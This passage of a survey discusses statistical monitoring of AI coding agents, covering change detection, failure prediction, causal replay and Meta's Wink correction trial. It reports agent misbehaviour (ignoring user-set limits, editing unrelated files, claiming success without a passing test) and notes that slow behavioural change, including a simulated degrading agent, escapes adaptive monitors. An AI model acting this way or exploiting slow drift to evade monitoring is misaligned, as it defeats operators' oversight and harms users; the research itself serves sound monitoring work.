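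A simple bet also requires the analyst to know what might change. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that learns this from the data as they arrive. At each step, the software estimates when a change might have happened and trains a classifier to distinguish the data before that point from the data after it. It then bets that the next observation will resemble the later data. The return is the classifier's score for that observation minus the average score of a calibration set collected earlier. The software chooses the classifier before it receives the observation, so it can't tailor the bet to the result.

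The calibration set approximates normal behaviour, so the guarantee becomes exact only as the set grows. In simulations, a set of 30 observations was enough to keep false alarms at or below the target rate, but ten were too few when the target was one false alarm per 10,000 observations.

Zhou and colleagues compared several versions of this method with monitors that used a measure fixed in advance. Some versions used embeddings, others used yes-or-no questions that a language model generated, and one averaged the two.

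| Data | Change | Fastest versions |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Reviews mentioning ambience rose from 52% to 88% | Proposed questions, then the average |
| Bird photographs | Yellow bills rose from 17% to 64%, or white crowns from 30% to 95% | The average, then proposed questions |
| Clinicians' edits to notes drafted by an AI scribe | The vendor updated the model | The average and embeddings |

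The scribe data came from real use in a hospital's rheumatology department. All the adaptive versions detected the update much faster than the fixed monitors. Detection with the proposed questions was slower here, but the questions helped explain the change. For instance, the answer to questions about unnecessary content in the drafts, or its removal, was yes for an average of 79% of notes before the update and 60% afterwards.

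This is good evidence that the method can detect a real update, but it comes from a single update whose date the researchers knew. The method also assumes independent observations, and the researchers built each test stream by drawing notes from a pool of older notes and a pool of newer ones, which removed any clustering in the order in which clinicians wrote them. The observations were clinicians' edits rather than an agent's actions, which can depend on one another. In the renaming job, for example, a third blind edit is almost certain after two others, so a bet at odds of 10% would no longer be fair and the guarantee would fail.

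*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) applied betting to agents in a small replay of recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using agents under attack. One monitor bet on a single alternative rate, and another spread its bets over several. In 48 sequences of four tasks, the single-rate monitor raised 31 alarms, after 2.68 tasks on average, while the other raised 25, after 2.36 tasks. These averages leave out the sequences that ended without an alarm, 17 for the single-rate monitor and 23 for the other, so they don't show that spreading the bets is faster. Many real sessions are also short, so an analyst who reports only the average delay will make a detector look better than it is.

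### Baselines that adapt

Some change in an agent's behaviour is normal. An agent with a memory may gradually learn where to find a project's settings, and a test that compares its behaviour with a fixed baseline would eventually flag this. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) compares fixed baselines with adaptive ones. A control chart raises an alarm when a measure is more than *k* standard deviations from its average. A fixed chart calculates the average and standard deviation once, from an early period, while an adaptive chart recalculates both from the most recent observations.

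The researchers simulated five language-model agents that asked each other questions and stored the answers. Forty of the questions had permanent answers, and ten had answers that changed. The chart tracked a summary measure of how the agents' answers differed from one step to the next. It raised repeated alarms as the agents learned when the baseline was fixed, but the measure stayed mostly within its limits when the baseline was the previous 200 steps.

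Helm and colleagues then made one agent give a fixed, useless reply in up to 75% of its answers, starting at step 400. When the agent reached that level within 10 steps, the adaptive chart clearly showed the change. When it took 800 steps, the chart's limits moved with the measure and the chart mostly failed to show the change. In that case, the other agents' accuracy declined slowly and stayed low.

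The same thing could happen with blind edits. If their share rises from 10% to 30% at half a point a week, and the baseline is the average of the previous four weeks, each new week's share is only 1.25 points above the baseline. With 100 edits a week, chance alone gives the weekly share a standard deviation of 3 points at the start. The trend would be unlikely to trigger an alarm on the chart, even though the share triples.

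Sudden changes also disappear from an adaptive chart, but faster. Helm and colleagues prove that once the whole window contains data from after the change, the chance of an alarm returns to the ordinary false-alarm rate. They acknowledge that their own simulation doesn't satisfy the proof's assumption of independent observations with a stable distribution. A CUSUM has the same weakness if its baseline comes from a moving window. It can keep the evidence accumulated while the change was entering the window, but little evidence accumulates if the change is slow enough.

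The researchers conjecture that no monitor can both accept all legitimate learning and detect every slow attack. An operator can still keep an old reference period alongside the adaptive baseline and compare the two every month or so. The comparison will also flag harmless learning, so a person has to judge the results. The experiments monitored simulated agents' answers rather than tool calls, but the argument about the baseline applies to any measure.

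### When old behaviour returns

A single alarm suits a change that happens once and lasts. Some changes go back and forth, for example when a service switches to a cheaper model at busy times or a team does maintenance every Friday. For these, the analyst would have to collect a new baseline after each alarm, even though the log already contains examples of the behaviour.

A regime-switching model treats each kind of behaviour as a state that can recur. One form is a hidden Markov model whose states last for days instead of a few steps. Each state can have its own transition matrix.

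A regime model gains precision by combining data from all the visits to a regime. If an agent has spent ten periods of 50 edits in a regime with 10% blind edits, the model can estimate that rate from 500 edits, with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. A method that starts again after every alarm has only the latest 50 edits, which give a standard error of 4.2 percentage points. The regime model can also detect a return to old behaviour within a few observations, because it already has a description of that behaviour.

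Such a model can misclassify new behaviour. If it has learned regimes with 10% and 30% blind edits, and a faulty update raises the rate to 50%, it will give a high probability to the 30% regime. The analyst should therefore also track how improbable the data are under the best-fitting regime, perhaps with a CUSUM. There is no evidence that a regime will recur if it has occurred only once, so a single switch is better described as a change point.

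### Fixed probe tasks

All of these methods can detect a change in a log without showing whether the agent or its users changed. Adjusting statistically for the mix of tasks can help if the log has the right labels. Probe tasks address the problem directly by holding the work constant. An operator gives the agent the same tasks every night, in the same starting conditions, and compares the results over time.

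If blind edits rise from 10% to 30% in users' sessions but stay at 10% on the probes, the likely cause is a change in what users ask for or how they work. If they rise on the probes too, the model or the harness must have changed. Keeping an old copy of the harness helps separate those two, because a rise that also appears with the old harness points to the model. The operator should repeat each task several times, since an agent can behave differently from one attempt to the next.

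In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 model endpoints, the addresses at which companies offer particular models. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and asked for one token in reply. Some services also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and the team compared these between adjacent windows of 24 replies. Identical requests give slightly different probabilities, so the researchers reported a change only if the difference was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

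They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Thirty-four of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and which users might expect to stay the same. The researchers had no independent record of real changes. They asked some of the providers about earlier cases. None confirmed a specific change, although one said it made changes regularly.

Tests on models that the researchers deliberately altered give stronger evidence that the method works. The method could detect a single step of extra training, and its average AUROC was 0.915, compared with 0.878 for repeating 100 algebra questions. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint, compared with $332 for the algebra questions. But only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach on one large gateway returned the probabilities the method needs.

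These results are about model outputs, so they don't show whether an agent using the endpoint would read fewer files. A change in the harness could also alter the agent's behaviour without affecting the reply to "x". New hardware, new software or a new model could each change the probabilities, and Chauvin and colleagues don't try to distinguish these causes. In one case, the tokens changed but the probabilities didn't, probably because of a superficial change in how the model's text was encoded.

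Probes that measure an agent's habits have to be whole tasks. The coding tasks that Wang, Xie and colleagues designed to identify models show that this is feasible, although the researchers weren't tracking one agent over time. Even good probes miss changes that appear only under conditions the probes don't include. For example, the Claude Code bug that deleted reasoning after an hour's idleness would not have affected a nightly task that ran without a break.

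### Choosing a method

Analysts have used moving windows on logs of real agent work, for example to produce the weekly figures in the Claude Code case. Researchers have tested CUSUM and betting methods on agents' benchmark runs, mostly to detect failing or unsafe runs rather than change over weeks. Segmentation, Bayesian online detection and regime switching come from general statistics.

| Situation | Method | Data needed | Main failure | Evidence on agents |
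|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a rate from week to week | Moving window | Enough events in each window | Blurs sudden changes and misses small ones | Logs of real use |
| Watching for a particular change | CUSUM | A reliable ordinary rate and a rate to detect | Clustered actions cause false alarms | Benchmark runs |
| Dating changes in a finished log | Penalised segmentation | The whole log and an estimate of its noise | Treats noise or a gradual trend as steps | Borrowed |
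| Judging whether behaviour has just changed | Bayesian online detection | Assumptions about how often changes occur and what follows them | Wrong assumptions give misleading probabilities | Borrowed |
| Checking continuously, perhaps for an unknown change | Betting test | A sample of normal behaviour | Dependent observations break the guarantee | Benchmark runs |
| Allowing for normal drift | Adaptive control chart | A recent period of acceptable behaviour | Absorbs slow change | Simulated agents' answers |
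| Recognising behaviour that returns | Regime-switching model | Several visits to each regime | Assigns new behaviour to an old regime | Borrowed |
| Separating a changed model from changed use | Fixed probe tasks | Repeated runs of the same tasks | Misses conditions absent from the tasks | Model outputs over time; agents only for identifying models |

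## What a pattern says about success and failure

Many studies of agents' logs are meant to explain why agents fail. Counting can show that a pattern, such as a long series of searches, is more common in failed runs. That may be enough for an operator who only wants to predict failures, but it doesn't establish that the pattern causes them or that agents would succeed more often if they avoided it.

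### Predicting failure

Cho and colleagues trained a classifier to predict failure on nine of their benchmark datasets. Its features included how often a run visited each state of the transition graph, the error rate and message length in that state, and how surprising the run's transitions were. They tested it on a held-out 20% of runs. The table gives the AUROC, which measures how well the classifier ranks failed runs above successful ones (0.5 is chance). The middle column is for a simpler classifier that used only the run's length and the entropy of its actions.

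| Dataset | Length and entropy | All features |
|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, telecom | 0.725 | 0.941 |
| WebArena | 0.718 | 0.903 |
| ATBench (safe or unsafe runs) | 0.555 | 0.894 |
| AgentNet | 0.724 | 0.890 |
| tau2-bench, airline | 0.625 | 0.864 |
| SWE-agent | 0.690 | 0.799 |
| tau2-bench, retail | 0.596 | 0.779 |
| OSWorld | 0.770 | 0.774 |
| SWE-smith | 0.695 | 0.703 |

The extra features help a great deal on the customer-service and safety tests but hardly at all on OSWorld and SWE-smith. Some of the improvement may come from the more flexible classifier used with these features.

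A fairer comparison on SWE-agent used the same type of classifier throughout. A few summary statistics, such as length and entropy, gave an AUROC of 0.782. Adding the frequencies of actions and transitions raised it to 0.793, and the features of the graph's states gave 0.813. But only the graph features included error rates and message lengths, so the final gain of 0.02 may not come from the graph itself.

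These scores are for finished runs, and one of the strongest signs of success on SWE-agent was that the agent had submitted its work. By then, an operator could test the work instead of predicting whether it was correct. In a separate test on partial runs, the AUROC was 0.656 after a quarter of the run, 0.726 after half and 0.773 at the end. Even the early scores may overstate how well live monitoring would work, because an operator can't tell when a run is half finished until it ends.

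### An early-warning monitor

Cho and colleagues also simulated a monitor that stops runs early using simple rules, mainly a threshold on how much a run cycles through the same states. On SWE-agent, it raised alarms 32% of the way through a run on average. 85.9% of its alarms were correct (precision) and it caught 95.5% of failures (recall), for a combined F1 score of 0.904.

In the test set, 84.3% of runs failed, so a monitor that flagged every run would have a precision of 84.3%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.914, slightly better than the real monitor's. The published figures imply that the real monitor flagged about 322 of the 337 failed runs and about 53 of the 63 successful ones. Stopping every flagged run would have saved a lot of computing, but only because it would have stopped nearly every run, including about five in six of the successful ones.

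On the airline tasks, the monitor's alarms were correct 1.27 times as often as random alarms would have been. On the retail tasks, they were correct slightly less often than random ones. On SWE-smith, the monitor caught every failure but was no more precise than flagging every run.

### When failures are rare

The share of runs that fail, called the base rate, has a large effect on how useful an alarm is. Suppose 1% of an agent's runs fail, and a detector catches 90% of the failures but wrongly flags 5% of the good runs. In 10,000 runs, it flags 90 of the 100 failures and 495 of the 9,900 good runs. Only 90 of its 585 alarms, or about 15%, are correct.

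In general, if a share *p* of runs fail, and the detector flags a share *r* of the failures and a share *f* of the good runs, the share of correct alarms is

*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

If 84.3% of runs failed, as on SWE-agent, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. If only 1% of runs failed, it could wrongly flag at most about 0.9% of successful runs for half its alarms to be correct. AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it compares one failed run with one successful run, however rare failures are.

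A small test set can also make an alarm look more reliable than it is. At its strictest setting, Cho and colleagues' monitor caught 11.3% of the SWE-agent failures with no false alarms. But the test included only 63 successful runs, so the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 5%. At that rate, if 1% of a deployed agent's runs failed, only about 2% of the alarms would be correct.

An alarm's value depends on what it triggers. An operator may accept many false alarms if each one only prompts a quick check, such as rerunning the tests. But if the alarm ends the run, most of the runs it ends would have succeeded.

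### Hard tasks, long searches and failures

A pattern can predict failure without causing it. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 easy tasks and 1,000 hard ones. It fails 10% of the easy tasks and 60% of the hard ones, and it makes a long search on 20% of the easy tasks and 70% of the hard ones. Among tasks of the same difficulty, runs with a long search fail just as often as runs without one. Yet 63% of failed runs contain a long search, compared with 35% of successful ones. Difficulty is a confounder because it affects both the searching and the outcome.

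*What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) looked for ten such patterns in 2,500 benchmark runs, in which five combinations of model and harness were given the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. One pattern was the search loop, defined as at least ten searches or file reads in a row without an edit or a test.

Search loops occurred in 56.1% of failed runs and 41.1% of successful ones. They were also more common on harder tasks. The benchmark's human annotators had rated difficulty by how long a fix should take, and the rate of search loops was 34.2% for tasks of under 15 minutes, 49.5% for tasks of up to an hour and 67.6% for longer ones. If the chance of a search loop depended only on these three levels of difficulty, 49.8% of failed runs and 43.5% of successful ones would contain one. Even this coarse measure of difficulty therefore accounts for about 6 of the 15 percentage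 points between failed and successful runs. The other 9 points could reflect an effect of searching, differences between the five combinations, or differences in difficulty within each level.

Shu and colleagues then applied the same definitions to 1,330 runs on a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The table gives the odds of finding each pattern in a successful run divided by the odds of finding it in a failed one, so a number below 1 means the pattern is more common in failed runs.

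| Pattern | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Search loop | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Reading a file three times in ten actions without editing it | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Five or more edits without a recorded plan | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Claiming success without a passing test after the last edit | 0.78 | 1.11 |
| Repeating the same search | 0.83 | 1.19 |
| Rereading a file after failed or reverted edits, at least twice | 0.55 | 1.34 |
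| No recognised test near the end of the run | 1.23 | 0.85 |

Search loops were the pattern most consistently linked to failure. Several other patterns were linked to failure in some cases and to success in others, as error rates were across harnesses in the study by Ma and colleagues. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, since the pattern of failed edits occurred in only 4.8% of the SWE-Bench Pro runs.

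The results for testing are also hard to interpret. On SWE-bench Verified, runs without a recognised test near the end succeeded slightly more often. But the software found a passing test in under 3% of all runs, so it probably missed many of the agents' checks.

### Different routes through the same task

Shu and colleagues controlled for the task more directly by comparing each failed run with a successful run on the same task. Their software lines up matching actions and looks for stretches where the two runs differ. They compared Codex with OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, using GPT-5.4 for both. In 95.0% of those pairs, the failed run searched, read or edited noticeably different files from the successful one.

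Most of this difference seems to come from the harnesses rather than from failure, because the figure was still 93.0% when the comparison of the same two harnesses wasn't limited to failed runs. It is therefore not strong evidence that failed runs go wrong by working on the wrong files. With Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and OpenCode, the figure was 38.5% for failed runs and 18.6% overall, so there the choice of files does seem to be linked with failure. Anyone comparing failed runs with successful ones should also compare successful runs with each other, to see how much two good solutions normally differ.

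### Holding the agent or the task fixed

The link between long runs and failure can reverse, depending on what the analyst holds fixed. Mehtiyev and Assunção studied benchmark runs by 19 agents on the same 500 tasks. Every agent's failed runs were longer on average than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But when they compared different agents on the same task, successful runs were longer. On the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed ones 39.6.

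Neither comparison isolates the effect of length. An agent fails more often on hard tasks, which take more steps whether or not it succeeds. On any one task, the successful runs come mostly from stronger agents, which may take more steps in general. Comparing repeated attempts by one agent at one task would hold both fixed, but Mehtiyev and Assunção had only one attempt by each agent at each task. Repeated attempts would also be informative only on tasks that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

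Three other habits did distinguish the more successful agents. The table gives the rank correlation between each habit and the share of tasks an agent solved.

| Habit | Correlation with success |
|---|---|
| Waiting longer before the first edit | +0.68 |
| Spending more of the first ten steps on edits | −0.78 |
| Spending more of the run on tests and other checks | +0.50 |

Task difficulty can't easily explain these correlations, because all the agents attempted nearly the same tasks, and the six agents studied more closely kept much the same habits on simple and complex ones. But the quality of the model could explain them. Claude 3 Opus usually edited immediately and solved 15.1% of the tasks, while agents with the much newer Claude Opus 4.5 solved over 78%, and one of them made its first edit at step 9.4 on average. A better model might read more before editing and also write better fixes,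 in which case making an older model read first might achieve little. The correlation for checking is also uncertain. With only 19 agents, its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8, and one agent solved 78.5% of the tasks while spending 0.1% of its steps on checks.

Mehtiyev and Assunção suggest that a monitor could save compute by flagging runs in which the agent edits too early. Their evidence doesn't show that this would work, because it compares agents rather than runs. If an agent edits early on every task, the monitor would flag all its runs, including the successful ones.

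### Responses to trouble

A pattern can also be more common in failed runs because agents turn to it when something has already gone wrong. In the benchmark study of Gemini 3 Flash by Aggarwal and colleagues, the agent switched from the graphical program to a command line or another tool in 38% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Switching may cause failure, for example if the new tool saves a file in the wrong format, but it may equally be a sensible response to a menu that doesn't work. Deng's plan-explore-plan loop may likewise be either a cause of failure or a response to a problem.

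Switching could even help, despite its link with failure. The published rates imply that about one in eight runs with a switch succeeded, compared with one in four of the others. If the agents that switched were already stuck, and only one in 20 would have succeeded by carrying on, then switching more than doubled their chances. In that case, a developer who removed the command line because of the original figures would have made the agent worse.

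The order of events is some evidence of cause. If most switches came after several failed clicks, trouble probably led to switching rather than the reverse. But even a detailed log can't show what would have happened if the same agent had kept clicking.

### Replaying a run from the same point

One way to find out is to return to the moment just before the action and try something else. The experimenter restores the files and the agent's prompt as they were at that step, lets the agent continue many times, and compares the outcomes after different next actions. For a step *t* with two possible actions, *a* and *b*, the effect of choosing *b* is

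E[*Y* | *h*, do(*b*)] − E[*Y* | *h*, do(*a*)]

where *Y* is the final outcome, *h* is everything that happened before the step, and "do" means that the experimenter sets the action.

Every replay starts with the same task and the same history, so difficulty can't differ between them. If the agent sometimes chooses *a* and sometimes *b* from this point, the choice depends only on randomness in how the model generates text. Comparing the outcomes is therefore a fair experiment.

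*What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to a benchmark in which agents had to find the files relevant to a bug. The method requires that the same action always gives the same result, and that the log holds everything the model saw. The researchers re-executed 100 actions three times each and got the same results every time, and the harness never compacted a conversation. In real use, either condition may fail, because websites change and compaction can remove what the agent knew.

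Agents varied their next action at some steps but repeated the same one at others. When an agent always takes the same action, replaying the step gives no information about the alternatives. If a coding agent always runs a test after a particular edit, for example, replays can't show what would have happened without the test. For such steps, He et al. substitute a different action, execute it, and let the agent continue from the real result. This answers a slightly different question, because the agent might never have chosen that action.

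A more serious limitation is that an ordinary log usually contains only one continuation from each point. An analyst can look for similar moments in other runs, but those runs have different histories, which again confound the comparison.

He and colleagues replayed 190 points from 38 tasks, eight times each, and found the effects of individual steps too weak to locate with a practical number of replays. If an agent succeeds about half the time, detecting a 10-point difference in success rate between two actions takes nearly 400 replays of each. The study ran 1,901 continuations in 12.7 hours, so at that pace a single comparison would take about five hours. Some mistakes are plainly decisive, such as deleting the wrong database, but small effects among dozens of ordinary steps are much harder to find.

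Asking a language model to read a whole run and name the step that caused the failure takes far less effort. But He and colleagues found that the models' judgements shifted systematically when they could also see the later steps. They conclude that the models often identify the steps that seem most relevant to the failure, without showing that a different action would have prevented it.

### Correcting agents in production

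Even if a pattern causes failure, preventing it may not help. An agent forced to edit after ten searches might edit the wrong file. The best test is to intervene in only a random half of the runs. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of this kind at Meta, where thousands of developers use a coding agent in their editor.

The team first studied hundreds of runs that users had marked with a "Dislike", then used language models to look for the same problems in 42,807 runs from real use. They found at least one problem in 29.2% of runs:

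| Misbehaviour | Example | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Not following instructions | Ignoring a limit the user set | 16.0% |
| Failed tool calls | Repeatedly sending invalid arguments | 14.0% |
| Unrequested changes | Editing files unrelated to the request | 6.6% |
| Loops | Making the same call three or more times in a row | 5.2% |

The correction system Wink has a second model read the run at regular intervals while the agent keeps working. If the model detects a problem, the harness adds advice, hidden from the user, to the agent's conversation. In one case, a user had asked for a thorough review with a particular tool, but the agent began collecting the changes and reading the code itself. Wink's advice was to call the requested tool with the right setting, and the agent did so.

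The team required the models that measured these problems to be right in at least 80% of the runs they flagged. Loops occur in only about one run in 20. If loops were more common than that in the examples used to check the models, a larger share of the loops flagged in real use would be false alarms than in the check. When Wink itself raises a false alarm, it gives corrective advice to an agent that was working normally.

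The trial lasted 15 days, with Wink switched on for half of the traffic. Nanda and colleagues report statistically significant reductions in failed tool calls, text processed per session, and how often engineers had to intervene. This is much better evidence than the correlations, because users with hard tasks should have been about equally common in both halves. But with this much traffic, even a small reduction can be statistically significant, and none of the three measures shows whether the finished code was correct.

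The finding that agents recovered in 90.9% of cases is more striking but is weaker evidence. It covers 5,194 conversations in which Wink intervened exactly once, and a language model judged whether the problem had returned within the next 15 steps. Choosing conversations with one intervention raises the recovery rate, because an agent that kept misbehaving would probably have triggered another. When Wink intervened more than once, the rate was about 80%. A manual check of a few dozen runs also found that only about 86% of those the language model had marked as recovered had actually recovered.

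The recovery rate also has no comparison group. An agent that sends an invalid argument often sees the error message and corrects itself, so some of these agents would have recovered without any advice. Running the detector silently in the other half of the traffic would have shown how many. The difference between the two recovery rates would measure the effect of the advice. Calculating it separately for loops, failed calls and ignored instructions would show which are worth correcting.
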